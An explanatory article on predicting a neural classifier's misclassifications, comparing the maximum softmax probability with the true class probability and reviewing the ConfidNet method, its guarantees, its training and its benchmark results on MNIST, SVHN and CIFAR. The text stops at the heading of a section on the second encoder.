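# Predicting a classifier's errors by regressing its true class probability

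## What is misclassification prediction, and why is the top softmax probability an imperfect guide?

Misclassification prediction is the task of scoring each prediction of a fixed classifier so that wrong predictions rank below right ones. Much of the literature calls it failure prediction or failure detection. The score helps a user decide which predictions to act on and which to check. A hospital could accept the high-scoring diagnoses and send the rest to a doctor, and a car could fall back on another sensor when the score is low.

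Most neural classifiers already produce a candidate for this score, the probability they assign to their own answer, but it is often high when the answer is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing it with the output of a second network, ConfidNet, which estimates the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class.

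### From logits to an accepted or rejected prediction

A neural classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier predicts "cat". The largest probability, 0.84, is the maximum class probability (MCP), also called the maximum softmax probability or softmax response.

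Adding a score and a threshold to a classifier gives a selective classifier, also known as a classifier with a reject option. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a pair $(f, g)$. Here $f$ is the ordinary classifier, and $g$ equals 1 (accept) if the input's score reaches a threshold $\theta$ and 0 (abstain) otherwise. The two measures of its performance are coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those inputs.

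Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. A user can cap the risk and look for the highest coverage under that cap, or fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk; *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as two separate optimisation problems. Geifman and El-Yaniv capped the risk, using MCP as the score. Their network classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 93.5% accuracy. With the threshold set for a target error of 1%, the system gave an answer for 78.6% of held-out images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. MCP therefore carries a good deal of information about errors, and it requires no computation beyond the forward pass that produces the prediction.

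### Why errors can score high

MCP is the largest of $K$ class probabilities, which sum to 1, so it cannot fall below their average, $1/K$. With two classes, it is always at least 0.5, however poor the prediction. But with a hundred classes the minimum is only 0.01, so this lower bound can't be the main problem with MCP.

A bigger problem is that MCP measures the probability of the winning class, whether or not that class is correct. If the animal in the example is really a dog, the prediction still scores 0.84, while the correct class got 0.11. In the journal version of their paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) illustrate a related problem with entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. They compare a correct prediction with probabilities 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01 to a wrong one in which the correct class has 0.34 and a rival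 has 0.65. Entropy is identical in the two cases. They use the example to criticize entropy, but it applies equally to MCP, which is 0.65 both times.

The exponential in the softmax and the training process both push the winning probability towards 1, even on errors. Each extra unit of logit multiplies a class's weight by about 2.7, so modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

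Training also encourages overconfidence. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by making its predictions more confident. The network still makes mistakes on new data, where its top probabilities are too high on average. In their experiments, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the network's depth and width.

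### Ranking and calibration

Calibrating the probabilities doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. Guo and colleagues call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and every prediction gets the score 0.8, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't separate errors from right answers. Conversely, halving every score of a perfect error detector ruins its calibration but doesn't change how it ranks predictions.

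Temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues recommend, shows how much these two properties can differ. It divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities, and as $T$ grows they all approach $1/K$. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the prediction stays the same. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, adjusting this one parameter cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

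Corbière and colleagues argue that temperature scaling doesn't help detect errors, because it doesn't change the ranking of the confidence scores. The claim about ranking is strictly true for two classes, because MCP then equals $1/(1+e^{-|z_1-z_2|/T})$, which increases with the gap between the two logits at every temperature.

With three or more classes, changing the softmax temperature can change how images rank by top probability. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40 on one class and 0.20 on each of the others. At the original temperature, A ranks first because its top probability is 0.45 and B's is 0.40. At $T = 0.3$, the top probabilities become 0.594 for A and 0.771 for B, so B ranks first. The order changes because A's top two probabilities are closer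 together than B's. At very low temperatures, the ranking depends only on the gap between the top two logits, whereas at very high temperatures it depends on the gap between the top logit and the average.

Temperature scaling can reorder predictions, but it isn't designed to move errors to the bottom of the ranking, and mostly doesn't. The reordering probably matters little in practice, though the evidence is mixed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found in experiments on images and text that temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. The paper also cites earlier work in which temperature scaling improved abstention, and other work arguing that calibration can make abstention worse.

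### Measuring the ranking

Several metrics are in common use, and they can disagree. A small made-up list shows what each of them counts. Here are ten predictions in order of score, two of them wrong:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |

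AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight right predictions and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. Three right predictions score above the wrong one at 0.93, and seven score above the wrong one at 0.58. The right prediction therefore scores higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.625. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that any increasing transformation of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC does not measure calibration.

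The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate is the share of errors that pass when the threshold is just low enough for 95% of the correct predictions to pass. A lower rate is better. In the list, 95% of the eight correct predictions is 7.6, so all eight have to pass. This lowers the threshold to 0.52, where both errors also pass, giving a rate of 100%. With so few predictions, a single low-scoring correct one determines the result.

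AUPR-error is the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are the class to be found. To compute it, we flag predictions starting from the lowest score. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. Flagging the two lowest scores catches one of the two errors, with a precision of 1/2. Catching the other requires flagging the seven lowest, with a precision of 2/7. The average of the two precisions, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.39.

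Ranking a large test set at random would give an AUPR-error about equal to the error rate, so AUPR-error depends heavily on how common errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results with MCP show this effect.

| Dataset | Test error | AUROC | AUPR-error | AUPR-error of a random order | Mean MCP on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 48% | 1.7% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 43% | 5% | 80% |
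| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 62% | 21% | 66% |

MCP has its best AUPR-error and its worst AUROC on CIFAR-100. Both figures are correct, but comparing AUPR-error across classifiers with different error rates makes little sense. Corbière and colleagues still use it as their main metric because it measures error detection most directly, and they compare methods on the same classifier, where this problem doesn't arise.

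The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Keeping the five highest scores in the list of ten gives 50% coverage and one error in five, a risk of 20%. Keeping the top eight gives 80% coverage and one error in eight, a risk of 12.5%. The stricter threshold has the higher risk here, the same as accepting everything, because it keeps the error at 0.93 and rejects four correct answers. A perfect ranking would have zero risk up to 80% coverage. For a classifier of accuracy $a$, Rabanser and Papernot give the best possible selective accuracy at coverage $c$ as 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$.

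AURC is the area under this curve, or the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. For the ten predictions it is 0.131. A perfect order would still score 0.031, because at full coverage the accepted set includes the errors however they are ranked. Excess AURC subtracts this unavoidable part and leaves 0.100. On CIFAR-100, Corbière and colleagues measured an AURC of 0.113 for MCP and an excess of 0.052, so more than half of the AURC came from the classifier's error rate, which no confidence score can change. AURC and AUROC can also rank two confidence scores differently, because AURC gives extra weight to errors near the top of the list.

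By these measures, MCP is a decent score but could be much better. In the 2019 experiments of Corbière and colleagues, a threshold on MCP that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 47.5% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 67.9% on CIFAR-100.

Still, MCP has been hard to beat. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, MCP had a 10% error at 60% coverage, while dropout had more than 20%. Nine years later, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a score based on whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On clean data, the score detected errors less well than MCP in every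 model family tested. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 lower than MCP's, and it took 8 to 15 times the computation. MCP is therefore a serious baseline, and a proposed replacement should have to beat it on the same classifier.

### Correctness predictors before ConfidNet

The reject option dates to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and Cordella and colleagues suggested the top output probability as a reliability score for neural networks in 1995. Training a second model to assess the first model's outputs also predates ConfidNet. In machine translation, Blatz and colleagues (2004) estimated confidence with a model that classifies translations as correct or erroneous. Confidence estimators in speech recognition included recurrent networks that run over the lattice of candidate transcriptions.

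Corbière and colleagues acknowledge these precursors, and describe the method of Blatz and colleagues as similar to one of their own baselines, a network trained on correctness labels (1 for a right prediction, 0 for a wrong one). They mainly changed the training target. ConfidNet is also a second model, but it learns from the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, which can distinguish a near miss from an error where the correct class received almost no probability.

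## What is the true class probability, and what does it guarantee?

The true class probability (TCP) is the softmax probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. MCP depends only on the classifier's output, whereas TCP also depends on the label. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$ and predicted class $\hat{y}$, MCP is $p_{\hat{y}}$ and TCP is:

$$\mathrm{TCP}(x, y) = p_y$$

Three photographs from a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes show how the two scores differ:

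| Prediction | Cat | Dog | Fox | Correct class | MCP | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | cat | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | dog | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Near tie, wrong | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | dog | 0.48 | 0.47 |

MCP is 0.95 for both confident predictions, so the worst mistake in the table ties for the highest score. Its TCP is 0.03, the lowest in the table. The near tie scores almost the same on both measures. Its TCP is 0.47, and would have been 0.48 if the animal had been a cat. TCP therefore reflects both whether the classifier was wrong and how wrong it was.

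When the prediction is right, the predicted class is the correct class, and TCP and MCP are the same number. They differ only on errors, where TCP is lower (leaving aside exact ties). The gap has a minimum size, because the correct class and the predicted class are then two different classes, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

$$p_y \le 1 - p_{\hat{y}}$$

An error with an MCP of 0.6 has a TCP of at most 0.4, and one with an MCP of 0.95 has a TCP of at most 0.05. Confident errors are the hardest to catch with MCP, but they have the lowest upper limit on TCP.

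As Corbière and colleagues point out, TCP is also the exponential of the negative cross-entropy loss, so ranking predictions from high to low TCP is the same as ranking them from low to high loss. The three photographs have losses of about 0.05, 3.5 and 0.76.

### The two guarantees

For a classifier with $K$ classes, Corbière and colleagues state two properties:

- If TCP is above $1/2$, the prediction is right.
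- If TCP is below $1/K$, the prediction is wrong.

Corbière proves both in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022). The proofs require only that the probabilities are never negative and sum to 1.

Suppose that TCP is above $1/2$. The other classes then share less than $1/2$ between them, so no single one of them can reach $1/2$. For every other class $k$:

$$p_k \le 1 - p_y < \tfrac{1}{2} < p_y$$

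The correct class has the largest probability, so the classifier picks it.

Now suppose that TCP is below $1/K$, and that the prediction is nevertheless right. The correct class then has the largest probability, so none of the $K$ probabilities exceeds $p_y$. This gives:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \le K p_y < K \cdot \tfrac{1}{K} = 1$$

But the probabilities sum to 1, so some other class must have a larger probability than the correct one, and the prediction is wrong.

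MCP has no comparable property. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *$TCP_\alpha$*, study confidence scores for recognising ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. They point out that MCP can take values from $1/K$ to 1 for both right and wrong predictions, so an error is still possible at an MCP of 0.99, though less likely.

Still, the guarantees are fairly modest, and Corbière and colleagues call them "simple guarantees" in the journal version. They follow from the arithmetic of probabilities, so they hold just as well for a network with random weights as for a good classifier. Using them also requires knowing the correct class, and anyone who knows it can check the prediction directly.

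### The band between 1/K and 1/2

Neither guarantee applies when TCP lies between $1/K$ and $1/2$. The size of this band depends on the number of classes:

| Classes | Certainly wrong below | Certainly right above | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.499 |

With two classes, the TCP determines whether the prediction is right, except in an exact tie at 0.5. With ten classes, a TCP of 0.3 can occur with a right or a wrong prediction. The prediction is right if the other nine classes split the remaining 0.7 evenly, at about 0.08 each, and wrong if one of them gets all of it.

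The same construction works for any TCP $v$ strictly between $1/K$ and $1/2$. Splitting the remaining $1 - v$ evenly gives each other class less than $v$, because $v > 1/K$, so the prediction is correct. Giving it all to one other class gives that class more than $v$, because $v < 1/2$, so the prediction is wrong. The band therefore can't be narrowed using only TCP and the number of classes.

An error can have a higher TCP than a right prediction. If a classifier gives the correct class 0.48 and another class 0.51, it makes an error with a TCP of 0.48. A right prediction with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a TCP of only 0.40. Singh and colleagues conclude that, in general, no threshold on TCP can separate right predictions from wrong ones. Corbière and colleagues also define a variant, the ratio of TCP to MCP, which avoids this overlap by giving every right prediction a score of exactly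 1.

Singh and colleagues also object that the band widens with the number of classes, so the guarantees are weakest for problems with the most classes. This is true, but the width is $1/2 - 1/K$, so it is already 0.4 with ten classes and never reaches 0.5. Going from ten classes to a thousand mainly weakens the lower guarantee, because an error is then certain only if the correct class received less than a thousandth of the probability.

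In any case, the width of the band matters less than how many predictions fall inside it, and this depends on the classifier.

### Oracle TCP on CIFAR-10

Corbière and colleagues plotted histograms of MCP and TCP for the test predictions of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In his thesis, Corbière identifies the network as VGG-16, a standard 16-layer design. For each measure, they drew one histogram for correct predictions and one for errors. They used oracle TCP, which is computed from the real labels.

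With MCP, the histograms of errors and correct predictions overlap considerably. With oracle TCP, the errors shift towards zero, and Corbière and colleagues describe the remaining overlap as "extremely small in practice". The correct predictions keep the same high values because TCP equals MCP on each of them, so all of the improvement comes from moving the errors.

Their tentative explanation is that modern networks are overconfident, which fits the arithmetic above. A correct prediction can be in the band only if its MCP is at most 0.5, and an overconfident network makes few such predictions. An error with a high MCP leaves little probability for the correct class. With ten classes, any error with an MCP above 0.9 has a TCP below 0.1, where the lower guarantee applies.

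Many errors are less confident than that. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 experiment, the mean MCP on errors was 80%, and an error with that MCP can have a TCP of up to 0.2, which is inside the band. In *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, Tsiligkaridis (2020) compared the distribution of oracle TCP across several training methods on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. His method trains a Dirichlet network, which outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, and penalises evidence for wrong classes. He reports that it was the only method to put most of its errors below $1/K$. The other methods included ordinary cross-entropy training, so a large share of an ordinary network's errors can have a TCP of $1/K$ or more, where the lower guarantee doesn't apply.

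This doesn't contradict the histograms of Corbière and colleagues. Errors in the band cause overlap only if correct predictions fall there too. If nearly all correct predictions score above 0.5, TCP can still separate them from the errors very well, even though the lower guarantee covers only some of the errors.

If overconfidence explains the small overlap, a less confident classifier should have a larger one. If "cat" is the correct class for the earlier photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, its TCP is 0.84, well above the band, which runs from 0.33 to 0.5 with three classes. Temperature scaling with $T = 4$, a deliberately large value, lowers the TCP to 0.48. The prediction is still correct, but the TCP is now inside the band and no longer guarantees that. So the clean separation on CIFAR-10 may not hold for less confident classifiers.

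The CIFAR-10 histograms also use relative density, which scales right and wrong predictions separately and so doesn't show how many there are of each. Suppose a classifier gets 9,200 of 10,000 images right, and 2% of those right predictions fall in the band. That is 184 images, almost a quarter of the number of errors (800), but they would hardly be visible in a density plot.

### What changes when the label is missing

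The more serious problem is that computing oracle TCP requires the true label. When the classifier is wrong, TCP is the probability it gave the correct class, which is lower than MCP. Some of the separation in the histograms therefore comes from how TCP is defined, regardless of what the network has learned about its own mistakes.

With two classes, TCP is by definition above 0.5 on every correct prediction and below 0.5 on every wrong one, apart from exact ties. Oracle TCP therefore separates correct predictions from errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if the classifier guesses at random.

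The problem remains with more classes. Imagine a ten-class classifier that ignores its input and always gives 0.91 to the first class and 0.01 to each of the others. On a balanced test set, it is right 10% of the time. Its MCP is always 0.91, so it carries no information about errors and has an AUROC of 0.5. Its oracle TCP is 0.91 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, so the AUROC is 1. The classifier's output is the same in both cases, so this separation comes entirely from the label.

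The histograms therefore don't fairly compare two usable scores, but they do show that an accurate estimate of TCP would be very good at detecting errors, if a network could produce one from the image alone. This is a reason to try TCP as a training target, though whether it works has to be tested.

Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet to estimate TCP because the true class is unavailable at test time. Oracle TCP, $\mathrm{TCP}(x, y)$, depends on the image and its label, while ConfidNet's output, $\hat{c}(x)$, depends only on the image. If two images produce identical features, ConfidNet must give them the same score, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. Tsiligkaridis notes that error detection depends on how well a network can estimate TCP. In his CIFAR-10 experiment with an ordinary classifier, estimated TCP reached an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 89.2%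 for MCP, but this still leaves many errors ranked above correct predictions.

The guarantees proved for TCP need not hold for the scores that the model predicts either. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Corbière and colleagues listed this as a limitation.

Two examples in the paper support the reviewer's point. Both are images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For a digit that the classifier got right, Corbière and colleagues report an MCP of 0.816 and a ConfidNet score of 0.894. The image's real TCP is also 0.816, and TCP can never exceed MCP, so 0.894 is an impossible value. For a digit that the classifier got wrong, MCP was 0.596 and the ConfidNet score was 0.449. TCP would be 0.596 if the predicted class were correct and at most 0.404 otherwise, so 0.449 is also impossible. ConfidNet's scores were still more useful than MCP in both cases, since they were higher for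 the right prediction and lower for the wrong one. But a ConfidNet score above 0.5 doesn't prove that a prediction is right.

A weaker guarantee would still hold if the estimation error had a known limit. If every estimate were within 0.1 of the real TCP, an estimate above 0.6 would imply a TCP above 0.5, and therefore a correct prediction. A low average error doesn't provide this guarantee. A network could estimate TCP perfectly on 990 of 1,000 images and overestimate it by 0.9 on the other ten, all of which the classifier confidently misclassifies. Its mean squared error would be only about 0.008, but its estimates for those ten images would all be above 0.9. A user who wants to cap the error rate would therefore need to choose ConfidNet's threshold on labelled held-out data, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for MCP.

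## How is a network trained to predict it, and what did the first experiments find?

Every image in a classifier's training set has a label, so its TCP can be computed. ConfidNet learns from these examples to estimate TCP from the image alone. To train it, Corbière and colleagues first train a small confidence head on top of the classifier's features, then give the head its own copy of the feature extractor and train the two together.

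### Training the confidence head

In an image classifier, the encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layers turn the features into class probabilities. Corbière and colleagues train the whole classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss and then freeze its weights. They run each training image through the frozen classifier and record the probability it assigns to the correct class, which becomes the target for that image.

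ConfidNet receives the features from the classifier's penultimate layer and passes them through five dense layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before. The last layer produces a single number $a(x)$, and a sigmoid function turns this number into a score between 0 and 1, the same range as TCP:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(x)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights of these five layers to minimise the mean squared error over the $N$ training images:

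$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \hat{c}(x_i) - \mathrm{TCP}(x_i, y_i) \right)^2$$

The three photographs from the previous section show how this works. Suppose a half-trained ConfidNet gives them these scores:

| Prediction | TCP | ConfidNet score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.5929 |
| Near tie, wrong | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.0009 |

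The loss is the average of the last column, about 0.199, and almost all of it comes from the confident error. Lowering that photograph's score from 0.80 to 0.40 would cut the loss to 0.047 and move the photograph to the bottom of the ranking, although 0.40 is still far from its real TCP.

Squared error is a natural loss for estimating a number between 0 and 1. Corbière and colleagues also tried training on correctness labels and with a ranking loss, but both did worse in their tests.

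In his thesis, Corbière trains the head for 100 passes through the data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. He uses the images the classifier was trained on, with the same random alterations, and sets aside 10% for validation. He keeps the version of the head with the best AUPR-error on the validation images. ConfidNet therefore benefits somewhat from errors on images outside its training set, whereas MCP needs no such tuning.

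The depth of the head seems to matter little. Corbière varied the number of layers on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with 400 units in each hidden layer. Three layers were enough to beat MCP, and adding more made little difference.

### Fine-tuning a second encoder

The classifier's frozen features were trained to separate classes rather than to tell easy images from hard ones, so they may not be ideal for finding errors. In the second stage, Corbière and colleagues therefore train an encoder as well as the head.

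Corbière and colleagues copy the encoder. The original stays with the classifier and the copy feeds the confidence head, so both the copy and the head can change without affecting the classifier's predictions. If the original encoder's weights changed instead, the classifier's last layers would receive different features and make different predictions. The classifier could become less accurate, and the TCP values computed earlier would no longer describe it.

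The copy starts with the original's weights, and Corbière and colleagues try to keep it close to them. They turn off dropout, which randomly switches off units and could push the copy too far away. They also lower the learning rate to $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$, at most a hundredth of the rate in the first stage, and train for only a few passes. Fine-tuning with dropout left on brought no improvement.

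A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues asked why the confidence network shares parameters with the classifier, and whether the purpose was to save computation. Sharing does save computation, because after the first stage each new image passes through only one encoder and a few extra dense layers. After the second stage, it passes through two encoders, which Corbière and colleagues say doubles the overall computation. The two encoders can run in parallel, so the delay need not double, but the system needs more memory and processing power.

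### The classifiers and the competing scores

The first experiments on whole images used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Corbière and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and SVHN, and VGG-16 on the two CIFAR datasets. They also trained a perceptron with one hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST.

Another reviewer of the 2019 paper by Corbière and colleagues asked how accurate these classifiers were, since errors could be easier to find when the classifier is less accurate. The results in the 2020 version make it possible to work this out. The AURC of a perfect ranking depends only on the classifier's error rate $r$:

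$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\min} = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Subtracting the excess AURC from the AURC gives this minimum, which determines the error rate $r$. For MCP on CIFAR-100, the minimum is 0.0613, so $r$ is about 33%. The same calculation gives about 9% for CIFAR-10, 5% for SVHN, 2% for the MNIST perceptron and 1% for the MNIST convolutional network.

VGG-16 is a 2014 design, and these versions were not especially accurate even for their time. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 networks made roughly 40% fewer errors on both CIFAR sets. The experiments therefore don't show how ConfidNet performs on a highly accurate classifier of photographs.

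Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with MCP and two other scores:

- **Monte Carlo dropout**, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves dropout on at test time, runs the image through the network many times and averages the resulting probabilities. The score is the entropy of this average, with low entropy meaning high confidence.
- **Trust Score**, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the image with the training images. It divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class.

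If a classifier calls an image a cat, and the image is at distance 2 from the training cats and 6 from the nearest other class, its Trust Score is 6/2 = 3. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. Corbière and colleagues object that searching a large training set for neighbours takes a lot of time and memory, and that distances become less informative when the data have many dimensions.

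Monte Carlo dropout also takes a lot of computation. Corbière used 100 passes per image, while ConfidNet with its second encoder needs the equivalent of about two. Monte Carlo dropout also has the weakness of entropy described earlier. The two SVHN digits from the previous section had entropies of 0.786 and 0.787, although the classifier got the first right and the second wrong.

### The image-classification results

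Corbière and colleagues repeated each experiment five times in the 2020 version. These are the average AUPR-error values in percent, with the spread across runs:

| Classifier | MCP | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 47.25 ± 1.67 | 40.98 ± 1.24 | 52.13 ± 1.79 | 59.72 ± 1.90 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 36.08 ± 3.60 | 42.12 ± 5.52 | 33.47 ± 3.82 | 45.45 ± 3.75 |
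| SVHN, convolutional | 46.20 ± 0.50 | 45.15 ± 1.29 | 44.77 ± 1.30 | 48.64 ± 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 ± 0.69 | 48.08 ± 0.99 | 41.80 ± 1.97 | 53.72 ± 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 ± 0.41 | 71.88 ± 0.72 | 66.77 ± 0.52 | 73.55 ± 0.57 |

ConfidNet has the highest average in every row. Its lead over MCP is largest on MNIST, at 12.5 points for the perceptron and 9.4 for the convolutional network. The lead is 5.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.4 on SVHN and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Corbière and colleagues noted that the advantage seemed to shrink as the task became more complex.

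Trust Score beats MCP on the MNIST perceptron but falls well behind it on the CIFAR photographs. This fits the objection about distances in high dimensions, although the experiment doesn't isolate dimensionality as the cause.

The other two metrics give a less dramatic picture. AUROC is in percent, and the AURC values are multiplied by 1,000:

| Classifier | AUROC: MCP | AUROC: dropout | AUROC: ConfidNet | AURC: MCP | AURC: dropout | AURC: ConfidNet |
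|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 97.28 ± 0.20 | 97.10 ± 0.18 | 97.89 ± 0.14 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.49 ± 0.07 | 98.53 ± 0.12 | 98.72 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 92.93 ± 0.13 | 92.84 ± 0.08 | 93.15 ± 0.15 | 5.58 ± 0.14 | 5.70 ± 0.11 | 5.51 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.18 ± 0.32 | 90.70 ± 1.96 | 92.05 ± 0.34 | 12.66 ± 0.61 | 13.31 ± 2.63 | 11.78 ± 0.58 |
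| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.85 ± 0.14 | 86.71 ± 0.30 | 87.17 ± 0.21 | 113.23 ± 2.98 | 101.41 ± 3.45 | 108.46 ± 2.62 |

ConfidNet's AUROC is 0.2 to 1.3 points higher than MCP's. The largest gain is on CIFAR-100, where the gain in AUPR-error is smallest, so whether the advantage shrinks on harder tasks depends partly on the metric. A higher AUROC means that, when a correct prediction is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher confidence less often. On the MNIST perceptron, the share of such misordered pairs fell from 2.72% to 2.11%, a reduction of more than a fifth. The relative reduction was about a tenth on each of the CIFAR sets and only 3% on SVHN.

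A VGG-16 with a 9% error rate makes about 900 errors on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions also accepts 49.2% of the errors (about 440) with MCP and 45.1% (about 405) with ConfidNet. ConfidNet therefore detects about 35 more errors, but most of the errors accepted with MCP would still be accepted.

Some of the smaller gains are comparable to the spread across runs. On SVHN, the AURC is 5.58 ± 0.14 for MCP and 5.51 ± 0.09 for ConfidNet, and these figures alone aren't enough to tell which method is better. MCP always gives the same result for a given classifier and test set, so its spread must come from differences between the five classifiers. If ConfidNet did better on each of the five, its advantage would be more reliable than the overlapping ranges suggest. Judging this would take the spread of the difference between the two methods,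 but the published spreads are for each method separately.

The 2019 paper did not report how much the results varied between runs, and its largest gain turned out to be too high. On the MNIST perceptron, Corbière and colleagues reported an AUPR-error of 37.70% for MCP and 57.37% for ConfidNet, a lead of almost 20 points. In the five-run version, ConfidNet's lead is 12.5 points, mainly because MCP scores higher. Its other leads changed by less than two points.

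The thesis includes some clear failures by ConfidNet. In one SVHN image, the classifier labeled a 3 as a 9 with an MCP of 0.93, so the TCP was at most 0.07, but ConfidNet gave a score of 0.74. That was lower than the MCP, but a threshold of 0.7 would still have accepted the wrong prediction. Corbière notes that the failures he shows are blurry or confusingly shaped digits.

Corbière also tested whether ConfidNet's scores are better calibrated than MCP. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 22.4% to 15.6%, and on CIFAR-10 from 4.5% to 3.5%. On MNIST and SVHN, where MCP was already well calibrated, the gap grew slightly. Temperature scaling reduced the gap more on both CIFAR sets, to 5.2% on CIFAR-100, so he recommends it over ConfidNet for calibration.

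### Why dropout has the better AURC on CIFAR-100

ConfidNet has the best AUPR-error and AUROC in every setting. Corbière and colleagues write that it outperforms the other methods throughout, but Monte Carlo dropout has a clearly better AURC on CIFAR-100 (101.41 compared with 108.46). Dropout also lets through slightly fewer errors on MNIST with the convolutional network (5.03% compared with 5.32%) when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct predictions.

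The AURC result reflects the classifier more than the confidence score. Averaging many passes changes the predicted probabilities, and sometimes the predicted class, so dropout doesn't make quite the same errors as the original network. Dropout's excess AURC on CIFAR-100 is 46.45, so the unavoidable part of its AURC is 54.96, compared with 61.31 for ConfidNet. By the formula above, these unavoidable parts correspond to error rates of about 31% and 33%.

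Of dropout's 7.05-point lead, 6.35 points therefore come from making fewer errors and only 0.70 from ranking them better. Dropout and ConfidNet rank predictions about equally well on excess AURC, with scores of 46.45 ± 1.91 and 47.15 ± 0.95 respectively, a difference well within the spread.

Someone choosing a whole system might still prefer dropout here, because fewer errors are useful however they arise, although dropout needs the 100 passes. ConfidNet by design doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so it can't improve accuracy at full coverage.

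### How much the second encoder contributes

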